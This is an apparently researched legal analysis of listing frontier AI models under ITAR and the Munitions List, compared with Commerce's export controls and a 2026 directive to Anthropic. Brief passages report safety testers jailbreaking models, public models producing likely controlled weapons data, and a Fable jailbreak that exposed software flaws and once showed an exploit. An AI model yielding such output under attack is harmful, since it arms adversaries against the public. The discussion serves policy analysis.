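# Controlling frontier AI models as defense articles under ITAR and the US Munitions List

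## What the Munitions List is and how an AI model could be put on it

The United States licenses exports of weapons under one set of rules and exports of dual-use technology, meaning civilian technology with military uses, under another. So far it has treated frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, as dual-use technology. The alternative is to treat them as weapons by adding them to the US Munitions List. It is hard to say whether that would be wise, but the State Department could probably do it legally, and a company that objected would have few places to challenge the decision.

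The obvious thing to control is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the software and enough computing power can run the model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* warns that an adversary with the weights could run a model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights and sell access. Once the developer of an open-weight model has let anyone download the weights, a government has no later shipment to license.

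### The two licensing systems

The weapons rules are based on the Arms Export Control Act (AECA). Section 38 of the Act lets the President designate "defense articles" and "defense services" and regulate their export. The designated items make up the Munitions List. The President has delegated this power to the Secretary of State, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the list through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

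Dual-use items fall under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out that law through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include their own list, the Commerce Control List.

An item is normally controlled under either the ITAR or the EAR, not both. When a commenter assumed that BIS would also regulate some underwater drones that State was adding to the Munitions List, the State Department replied in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) that the EAR do not cover items on the list unless the ITAR specifically provide for it. Listing a model would therefore ordinarily remove it from Commerce's jurisdiction, and controlling it under both systems would require rules deliberately written to do so.

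Commerce has already used its own powers. On June 12, 2026, it told the AI company Anthropic that the company needed a license to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An earlier Commerce measure on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, was never enforced, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

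### The test for a defense article

Under section 120.3 of the ITAR (*22 CFR Part 120*), an article can qualify as a defense article by meeting the criteria of an existing entry on the Munitions List or by providing "the equivalent performance capabilities" of something on the list. If it does neither, it can still qualify if it "provides a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control."

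Equivalence is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the ITAR measure software's performance by how effectively it carries out "a designated function," and a model that drafts contracts and debugs code has no single designated function. A government lawyer could still argue for equivalence on one function at a time. The Munitions List includes software for designing stealth platforms and tools that simulate the effects of nuclear detonations. If a model could design stealth platforms as well as the listed software does, it would arguably provide equivalent performance, whatever else it can do.

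That argument would need test results, and the published evidence is thin. The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert who had previously analyzed jurisdiction questions for DDTC, asked public models from four leading US developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category of the Munitions List, according to the results published in Just Security. The institute did not manufacture anything to check the answers, and it did not disclose the categories. Even if a model's answer is technical data, its weights may not be a defense article, because being able to write out a controlled document does not make a model perform like a controlled weapon.

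The "critical advantage" test looks more promising for anyone who wants a model listed. Civilian purpose is a weak argument against listing, because under section 120.3 the intended use of an article after export is not, by itself, a factor. The section also has no exception for goods that foreigners can get elsewhere, unlike the EAR, which let BIS relax a control when comparable foreign items exist. Still, a model that barely outperforms a freely downloadable foreign one would be hard to describe as providing a critical advantage in the ordinary sense of the words.

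The State Department's treatment of underwater drones best shows how it applies the test to a product with civilian customers. The new entry covers uncrewed, untethered vessels rated above 3,000 pounds that can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. Commenters pointed out that oceanographers and the oil and gas industry use such vessels, and the department agreed that some of them had civil uses. It listed them anyway because a buyer could easily turn one into a weapon or a surveillance platform. It then wrote an exemption that lets companies take drones of up to 8,000 pounds abroad temporarily for specified civil work, as long as no foreign person gets ownership or control.

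Much of this also applies to a model that businesses use for routine programming and that an intelligence service could use to break into networks, but the threshold is harder to adapt. State chose 3,000 pounds because it judged that to be the smallest size that would allow significant weaponization, and a drone's weight is easy to measure. For a model, State would need a comparable figure, perhaps the computing power used in training or a score on a test of hacking ability, and a reason to think the military advantage starts there. It would also have to keep raising the figure, or the entry would soon cover ordinary products.

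### Routes onto the list

The usual way to add an item is **a State Department rule** amending the list, issued with the Defense Department's concurrence. State need not seek public comment first. It regards arms export control as a military or foreign affairs function, which the Administrative Procedure Act exempts from notice and comment, and its August 2025 rule included changes it had never proposed. Still, State often invites comments, as it did on the drone entry, which appeared in an interim rule in January 2025 and took effect that September. State would probably describe models by their characteristics, because a list of product names leaves gaps when a maker renames or slightly modifies an item, and AI developers often do both.

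**DDTC could rule that an existing entry already covers the model.** The ITAR provide a procedure called commodity jurisdiction for cases where it is unclear whether the list covers an item. The applicant files a form describing the item and the history of its design, development and use. DDTC consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and considers the item's form, fit, function and performance. It gives a preliminary response within 10 working days. If there is no final answer after 45 days, the applicant can ask for faster handling. Appeals go to more senior State Department officials.

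A frontier developer would have a decent argument that its main model falls outside many of the entries. Those entries cover software "specially designed" for a listed article, and the Code of Federal Regulations excludes from that phrase software developed for general purposes, with no knowledge that it was for a particular commodity or type of commodity. The developer needs documents from the time of development to prove this, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the software was for such a commodity. A company with ordinary product plans could probably meet this standard for its main model but might fail it for a version adapted for a missile program. The exclusion applies only to entries that use the words "specially designed," so it would not help against a new entry that described frontier models by their capabilities.

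**Category XXI**, the last on the list, temporarily covers articles that no other category describes, until State amends the proper one. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the decision to place an article there to a single official, the Director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy. The Director also decides whether to add a catch-all control and whether to make the article ineligible for particular licensing exemptions. Defense presumably must still concur, as it must for designations generally, since Category XXI is part of the list.

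This route can start from a commodity jurisdiction request. According to the State Department (2022), DDTC may conclude that an item warrants control even if it meets no existing entry and is not equivalent to anything on the list. DDTC must consider the item's function and performance and the controls that other nations impose. If other countries did not control frontier models, that would count against a listing, though not decisively. A developer that requested a ruling in the hope of clearing its model could therefore have it declared a defense article. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, Category XXI items are also excluded from the section 126.7 exemption for trade with Australia and the United Kingdom, which is open to most listed items, unless State determines otherwise in writing.

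**An act of Congress.** Congress could order the State Department to change the list. The LEAD Act of 2025, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2387* (2025), shows what such an order might look like, although it concerns drones and would loosen the controls on them. The bill would add a subsection to section 38 of the AECA declaring that certain drones count as manned aircraft and not as missile technology. It would then require the President, within 180 days of enactment, to "amend section 121.1 of title 22, Code of Federal Regulations," the Munitions List itself, to match. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June repeated the language.

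A bill on frontier models could borrow that operative sentence nearly unchanged, and the word "shall" would remove most of State's discretion over whether to act. Defining the covered models would take more work. The LEAD Act covers reusable drones already controlled under the ITAR and named in the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries. Drafters of an AI bill would have no such annex to cite, so they would have to either write a technical threshold into the statute, where only Congress could update it, or let State set the threshold, which would restore much of its discretion.

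### What follows from a listing

Anyone in the business of manufacturing defense articles in the United States has to register with DDTC and pay a fee, even if they never export. Manufacturing a defense article once is enough to require registration. Training a listed model would presumably count as manufacturing, so a developer with only American customers would have to register.

The developer would then need DDTC's approval for each export of the weights, and for each later transfer from one foreign country or user to another, unless an exemption applied. A defense article stays under the ITAR after someone builds it into an unlisted item, so exporting a medical or accounting program containing a listed model would also need DDTC's approval.

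Section 126.1 of the ITAR sets a policy of denying licenses for a group of countries that includes China, and exemptions generally do not apply to those countries. The State Department can also revoke a license without notice whenever it considers this "advisable."

Listing a model might affect work inside a laboratory more than it affects sales. The ITAR control technical data, meaning information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair or modify a defense article, along with software directly related to one. For a listed model, this could include training methods and internal documentation. Releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export," and it counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. If an engineer on a work visa was born a Chinese citizen and is now Canadian,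 giving that engineer controlled training notes would be an export to both Canada and China, and the license application for China would fall under the policy of denial. A colleague with a green card would be unaffected, because the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports* section does not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.

Universities and defense contractors comply with rules like these through technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits and logging. Just Security proposes the same for AI laboratories, though for the narrower problem of employees extracting controlled information from an internal model. If the model itself were the controlled article, the plan would have to cover much more of the company's daily work.

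A developer that kept its model's weights in the United States could still need approval to serve foreign customers. Providing a "defense service" also requires approval, and the term includes helping foreign persons anywhere to use a defense article. The definition does not mention hosted software, so whether it covers selling access to a chatbot is debatable. Helping a foreign company adapt the model to its own needs would be much harder to exclude.

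Under the ITAR, technical data does not include general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, or information in the public domain. But the ITAR define the public domain by a list of channels: newsstands, bookstores, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, government-approved releases, and fundamental research at accredited American universities. The list does not include posting on a public website, which the EAR's exclusion for "published" information does cover. A paper that a company puts online could therefore be free of control under Commerce's rules and arguably still controlled under State's.

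Willful violations carry a criminal fine of up to $1 million each, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The statute sets the civil maximum at $1.2 million per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the State Department adjusts the dollar figure for inflation. Civil liability is strict, so an honest mistake is no defense.

A developer that thought the listing itself was wrong would have little recourse in court. Section 38(h) of the AECA bars judicial review of the designation of items as defense articles in regulations, and State claims in the ITAR that decisions implementing the AECA are also exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The exception is constitutional claims, such as the First Amendment challenges that federal courts heard in the encryption cases of the 1990s. Otherwise, the developer would have to seek removal through the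 executive branch and Congress. State can add an item without notifying Congress first, but it must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one.

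## Military AI already on the list, and proposals to go further

The Munitions List already covers a good deal of military AI. Its entries describe what a system can do, such as fly in a swarm or tell a tank from a car, and they apply whether a programmer wrote the software or a model learned the task from data.

### What the list covers now

The clearest examples are in Category VIII, which covers aircraft. eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, current to July 9, 2026, includes flight control systems for drones "with swarming capability." These drones interact without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formation, and can adapt in real time to changes in their "operational/threat environment" or, if armed, coordinate their targeting. Another entry covers "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems," which adjust an aircraft's controls or path without input from a pilot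 or operator to reduce the danger from hostile threats.

Neither entry uses the words "specially designed," so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion for general-purpose software. A company that inspects wind turbines with drone swarms would have to show that its drones fall outside the description, which could be hard because a change in the wind is arguably a change in the operational environment. Category VI is broader still. It covers control systems for unmanned vessels that can perceive hazards, avoid them and obey the rules of the road without human intervention, which is roughly what a self-navigating cargo ship would need. The entry does not mention weapons or a military purpose.

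Category XI, on military electronics, covers radars that recognize targets from their structure at a resolution finer than 0.3 meters, electronic-warfare systems that jam an adversary's equipment, and software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that analyzes the electromagnetic spectrum. It also covers technical data "directly related" to any of these, and the ITAR treat directly related software the same way. A neural network trained to identify targets in returns from one of these radars would therefore almost certainly be on the list, even if the developer sold it separately from the radar.

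A project's funding or data can also bring it under the list. Category XI includes developmental electronic systems funded by the Defense Department, unless they are already in production, a commodity jurisdiction ruling has assigned them to Commerce, or the contract identifies them as for both civil and military use. An AI company with a defense contract therefore has a good reason to have the contract identify its system as dual-use. The category also includes any equipment or system "being developed using classified information." A model trained on classified files would be an obvious candidate, though State would have to decide whether a model by itself counts as a system.

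Category IX, on military training, has the wording that comes closest to covering an ordinary frontier model. It includes software that "can be used to model or simulate" battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons. Read literally, this would cover a frontier model, which can write a battle simulation on request. The State Department would probably resist that reading, because it would also cover programming languages and spreadsheets.

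The State Department rule that took effect on September 15, 2025 left both flight-control entries unchanged and added no entry for AI models. Besides the underwater drones discussed above, it added uncrewed vessels that can scuttle or destroy themselves to prevent recovery. It also made clear that the ground-vehicle category covers vehicles with wheels, tracks or legs, whether a person or a computer is driving. It removed some satellite-navigation equipment from the electronic-warfare entry to make civil navigation more resilient.

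The rule's entry for certain software that moves data between security domains extends to "all previous or derived versions" of that software. An entry for a frontier model would need similar wording, because anyone who holds the weights can train them a little further and produce a new version.

### A model tuned for a weapon and a model that could help design one

Suppose a company fine-tunes (further trains) a general-purpose model on recordings from a military receiver until it can identify hostile radars. The fine-tuned model is software directly related to a defense article. The original model might help an engineer design a jammer, but it is hard to tie to any one entry on the list because it can also help with unrelated tasks, such as preparing a tax return.

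Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) makes a similar distinction in a 2026 analysis of international controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 states, sets the de facto standard for military lists. The US list puts technical data under each category of weapon, while the Wassenaar list gives software and technology their own entries, ML21 and ML22.

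Software is controlled if a list specifically describes it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for the listed item to reach its controlled performance. Brockmann thinks algorithms, training data and finished models could all conceivably count as technical data, a form of technology. Basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt. Separate catch-all rules can cover unlisted software and technology intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

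To apply these tests, Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required," even when the finished model is controlled. Training data is more revealing because someone has selected and labeled it for a purpose. Arms makers often label their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes classification easier. The method helps much less with an off-the-shelf model that a military customer buys and builds into a larger system. Brockmann warns that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

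Even for fine-tuned models, the comparatively easy case, enforcement relies heavily on exporters to comply on their own. Exporters send models electronically, so the authorities rarely see a transfer, and proving a violation can require specialized audits and digital forensics. Some companies and researchers may not realize that they are exporters.

### Treating a model's answers as technical data

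A model that is not a defense article can still produce information that ITAR controls. ITAR defines technical data by its content, and Just Security argues that it makes no difference whether the information came from an engineer, a photocopied blueprint or a chatbot.

The Law Reform Institute's test, described earlier, is direct evidence that this already happens. The institute did not use jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), so a determined adversary would probably get more. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defenses more than 70 percent of the time.

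The result is still a proof of concept. Outsiders cannot tell whether the answers concerned missile guidance or high-capacity rifle magazines, which are also on the list, because the institute kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a roadmap. Nobody checked whether the answers work, which matters for the law as well as for the danger, because technical data has to be *required* for a defense article, and instructions that do not work are arguably not required for anything. The published account also does not compare the answers with what a user could have found in a library.

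The institute argues that if an answer to a user in China contains technical data, the developer is the exporter, at least when the same company develops a closed-weight model and runs the service. The EAR define the exporter as the person with authority "to determine and control" the sending of an item out of the country. The ITAR do not define the term, but they use it for whoever controls and carries out the export. The user is the recipient and so cannot be the exporter. The developer decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. Because civil liability is strict, the developer would not automatically escape it if a user tricked the model.

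A developer could reply that it controls access to the service but not what information crosses the border, since the user writes the request and no employee sees the answer. A telephone company also decides who gets a line, and we do not usually call it the exporter of what its callers say. The analogy is weak in an important respect, though, because the developer's own product supplies the technical content, and a telephone company's does not.

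The developer can better reply that much of what a model produces is already public. The institute accepts this for many answers, but argues that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contained. It adds that some training data may never have been released through channels that count as public domain under the ITAR. A private answer to one user is also not a publication. These points seem right, but they mean someone has to examine the answers one at a time.

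Developers cannot do that at scale, because classifying a piece of technical information can take an expert hours and the result depends on who receives it. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada and be off limits to a Russian in Russia. A chatbot has to reply in seconds to someone who may be lying about their nationality and location. A blanket refusal to discuss topics near the list would cut off legitimate researchers and manufacturers, while Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot continued without comparable restrictions.

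The institute therefore wants DDTC and BIS to issue risk-based guidance, concentrate on the most sensitive fields, allow more flexibility elsewhere, and account for what foreign models can already do. It considers a standard of zero failures unachievable. The proposal is sensible, but guidance alone would not change strict liability, so a developer that followed it would still be relying on the agencies not to penalize the occasional leak.

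### Who has proposed what

The Law Reform Institute, the clearest proponent of treating model outputs as technical data, thinks the law already does so and wants the agencies to explain how. It does not ask the State Department to list the models themselves, and its argument does not address open-weight models.

Current law already lists some models built for military functions, as the swarming and radar entries show. Brockmann suggests going further internationally by adding Wassenaar or European Union entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters that would make models and training data easier to classify. Brockmann also suggests that states declare which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. These suggestions are for governments in general, and SIPRI does not call for amending the US Munitions List.

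Listing general-purpose models by their computing power or capability would be a much bigger step, and officials have recently taken other approaches. The State Department's 2025 rule did not list them this way. The three export-control bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defense bill by December 4, 2026 deal with chips and chipmaking equipment. The ENFORCE Act and the June 2026 directive to Anthropic both rest on Commerce's powers, so supporting them does not imply support for an ITAR listing. Some of their supporters may prefer Commerce controls because the ITAR are much stricter.

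The State Department accepts suggestions from the public for items to add to the list, so a proposal would not need a sponsor in Congress. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how Congress itself reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999, moving control of them from the Commerce Department to the State Department after concerns about technology reaching China. Anyone who wanted to list frontier models by statute could cite this as a precedent.

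### Arms-sale review without a listing: the AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a chance to block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern," much as it can block major arms sales, but would leave the chips off the Munitions List. Its House sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would amend the Export Control Reform Act, so Commerce would continue to issue the licenses.

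Before approving a sale of covered chips, Commerce would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed license. It would also have to certify, among other things, that enforceable mechanisms keep the buyer from supporting the country's military or intelligence services. The committees would then have 30 days to review the sale, or 60 over the summer, and Congress could stop it by enacting a joint resolution.

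Nvidia's H200 chip would fall under this procedure. For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models, the June text requires Commerce to deny every license, with no waiver. The same ban applies to many less powerful chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. That provision exists because Nvidia designed an earlier chip, the H20, to fall just below the existing limits.

Congress's formal power to block an arms sale is limited because the President can veto a joint resolution. According to Khawam, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales without ultimately blocking one. Congress has more influence during a confidential review that usually starts 20 to 40 days before formal notice. During that review, a committee's chair or senior minority member can place a hold, and State generally waits until the parties have resolved the concern.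 This practice is voluntary, and the bill does not reproduce it. Khawam doubts that a similar practice would develop under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose.

The administration objected to the bill early on. When a social media post called it an assault on presidential authority, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, replied "Correct." Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that no court has struck down the equivalent procedure for arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January by 42 votes to 2.

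In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). China's government objected to the wider package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed for inclusion, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal describes a version that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and keep the 30-day window for other advanced chips. Congress had not enacted it as of December 4.

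Congress could write a similar rule for model weights. Congress would then review a developer's proposed transfer to China, but the developer would not have to register as an arms manufacturer or treat its training notes as technical data. The procedure would suit occasional transfers of weights much better than sales of model access, since a developer may sign up thousands of foreign customers in a day. The bill also freezes its chip thresholds until two years after Commerce submits a required AI strategy, which would be a very long time to leave a definition of "frontier model" unchanged.

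## Commerce's controls on frontier models, compared with a Munitions List entry

Commerce has tried to control frontier models twice. In January 2025 it published a detailed rule on model weights, which it never enforced. In June 2026 it sent one company a private letter, and within hours two of the most capable models were offline for everyone. Supporters of a Munitions List entry need to explain what State would do better than Commerce.

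### The rule on model weights

Some members of Congress doubted that Commerce had clear power over models. The Export Control Reform Act covers commodities, software and technology, and does not mention AI models. The ENFORCE Act, a House bill that Representative Michael McCaul and others introduced in May 2024, would have given Commerce express authority over AI systems and let it require licenses when Americans help foreigners build dangerous ones. The sponsors worried that American companies would otherwise strengthen China's military by accident.

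Congress had not passed the bill when Commerce acted under existing law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the Commerce Control List as ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. BIS chose training compute because it tracks performance reasonably well and because developers fix a compute budget before training starts. BIS did not control weaker models because it thought a control would be ineffective, since their weights were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers had similar models.

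The entry did not cover open-weight models. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and it judged that for the time being their benefits to safety researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted any closed-weight model less capable than the best open-weight one, since there is little reason to steal weights when better ones are freely available. The threshold would therefore have risen automatically as open-weight models improved, unlike one in a Munitions List entry based on a fixed number. However, the rule required the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department to keep judging which open-weight model was best.

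For models above the threshold, BIS required a license to send the weights to any country, with large exceptions. Companies headquartered in 18 places, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive weights without a license if they took specified security measures. They could also hold the weights at facilities in most other countries, but not in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries, including China. BIS would deny licenses by default for recipients in the rest of the world. It reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

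Two other choices matter for the comparison with ITAR. The license requirement did not apply to foreign staff of companies headquartered in the United States or the favored countries, so laboratories could have kept their foreign engineers at work. BIS also placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model, because it wanted foreigners to benefit from the models while the weights stayed somewhere safe.

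Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation." The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it in November 2026. The new restrictions in the November rule apply to chips, not models.

### The June 2026 directive

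Anthropic received the directive on June 12 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). It covered the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and barred even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States from accessing them unless the company got a license. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a license for a specified export. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

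In the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license for an export that carries an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

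The second provision is an odd basis for an order that treated Canadians the same as Russians. Commerce could answer that people could evade a ban limited to a few countries, because a Russian officer can easily pose as a Canadian online. That argument is reasonable for anonymous customers, but it does little to justify excluding Anthropic's own Canadian engineers, whose identities the company knew.

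The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Giving the government's version, David Sacks, the former White House AI lead, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the workaround made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities the government already knew about. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

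According to the law firm Steptoe, the jailbreak got the model to flag security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how a flaw could be exploited. That is some offensive capability, but much less than a finished cyber weapon. If Anthropic was right about the other models, restricting only its products would have added little security, because an attacker could have switched to a competitor's model. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. It was also still in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, so people were bound to suspect a grudge.

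On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5 only. It lifted the whole order on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had agreed to search for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government, and Commerce's AI laboratory had tested the company's new safety filter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

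Commerce quickly got safety commitments from Anthropic, but it did so by bargaining with a single company over a product already sold to the public. The R Street Institute objected that Commerce had no published criteria and was singling out a disfavored firm. The Cato Institute warned that laboratories would have to keep guessing what "creative" enforcement might come next. These seem to me the most serious criticisms of the episode, and they would apply even if the government was right about the jailbreak.

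### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content of particular answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. Particular answers might also count as controlled technology, an argument that also arises under ITAR. But Commerce could justify cutting off all foreign users only if access itself was an export, or at least if it had reason to think Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

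There is a strong case that access to a frontier model is not an export under Commerce's rules. Under the EAR, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user exchanges text with the model but does not see its weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June.

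Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model, giving someone access to it may amount to releasing it.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing distillation to recovering a program's readable source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but it is laborious, and the EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule anyway. I would not rely too heavily on this analogy, since BIS wrote that exclusion and could write a different one for models. The more basic problem for Commerce is that distillation takes an enormous number of queries. The risk of distillation might justify limits on suspicious bulk use,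 but it is a poor reason to block ordinary use by foreigners, such as a Canadian asking for help with a contract.

That example is close to the facts of the one lawsuit. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also argued that the models might be "informational materials," which a different statute protects from some controls.

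Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case therefore ended without a ruling on remote access, and Commerce could send a similar letter at any time.

Congress could settle the question. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item remotely over a network if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Read literally, this covers a model on an American server, but the House mostly had chips in mind. The examples in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) include a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center.

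The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still before the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

Opponents of the June directive treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks the power today. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls "do not apply to remote access" as currently written. Representative Gabe Amo said more cautiously that the law does not explicitly cover it. Courts tend to give little weight to a later Congress's view of an earlier statute, and only one chamber has voted on this bill. The EAR's definition of a release is better evidence of whether Commerce has the power.

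Commerce's November 2026 chip rule requires a license to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go to a data center supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Because the rule controls the shipment of the chips, Commerce need not claim that renting them out is an export. The same method would work for weights that a developer wants to copy abroad, but not for a model that stays on a server in the United States.

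### The same four acts under each system

Suppose an American company in California has trained a closed-weight model that is above the 10^26 threshold and better than any open-weight model. The company might give the weights to one of its engineers, an Indian citizen on a work visa, copy them to a data center owned by a British company, publish them on a website, or keep them in the United States and use the model to answer a question from a French user in Paris. With the Diffusion Rule gone and no letter in force, none of these actions would ordinarily need a Commerce license today, so the table uses the two controls that Commerce has written.

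| Act | EAR, under the Diffusion Rule as written | EAR, under a letter like June's | ITAR, if the Munitions List covered the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the weights to the engineer | No license | License required | License required |
| Copying them to the British data center | No license if the recipient meets the security conditions | License required | License required, unless the AUKUS exemption applies. Unsettled until State chooses a category |
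| Publishing them | No license | Unsettled: the EAR do not cover published software | Approval probably required. Unsettled because of free-speech objections |
| Answering the French user | No license | Commerce required a license. Unsettled whether it had the power | Unsettled: possibly a defense service, or an export of technical data |

The Diffusion Rule would have let the engineer keep working. Under the June letter, Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to Mythos for two weeks, until Commerce exempted them. Under ITAR, each of them would need authorization, and anyone who had ever been a Chinese citizen would probably never get it. Rozenshtein thinks even a control on weights under Commerce's rules would make it very hard for American laboratories to hire the foreign researchers they depend on. A Munitions List entry would make that difficulty permanent.

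ITAR might be less strict than its reputation suggests for the British data center. Section 126.7, the exemption for the AUKUS security partnership, allows many transfers among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States without a license. To qualify, the American developer must be registered with DDTC, the British company must be an authorized user, and the item must not be on State's list of excluded technologies. But an ordinary cloud provider may never have enrolled as an authorized user, and a listing in Category XXI would normally rule the exemption out. France, Germany and Japan, all of which the Diffusion Rule favored, have no equivalent exemption.

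The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the EAR does not cover widely disseminated software, which gives Anthropic a plausible way out of the directive. By the same reasoning, a company subject to a letter might escape it by releasing the weights publicly, which is presumably the outcome the government fears most. Commerce would surely reply that uploading the weights was itself an unlicensed export. State's narrower definition of the public domain closes most of this gap, but it somewhat restricts free speech and open research.

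Listing the model would not settle the question about the French user either. Under ITAR, as under the EAR, a release depends on whether a foreign person learns controlled technical information, and a chatbot's customer does not learn the weights. But State, unlike Commerce, could argue that hosting is a defense service, since running a listed model for a foreign customer looks much more like a service than a shipment. If the government's main worry is what foreigners can do with a hosted model, this may be the best legal reason to prefer ITAR.

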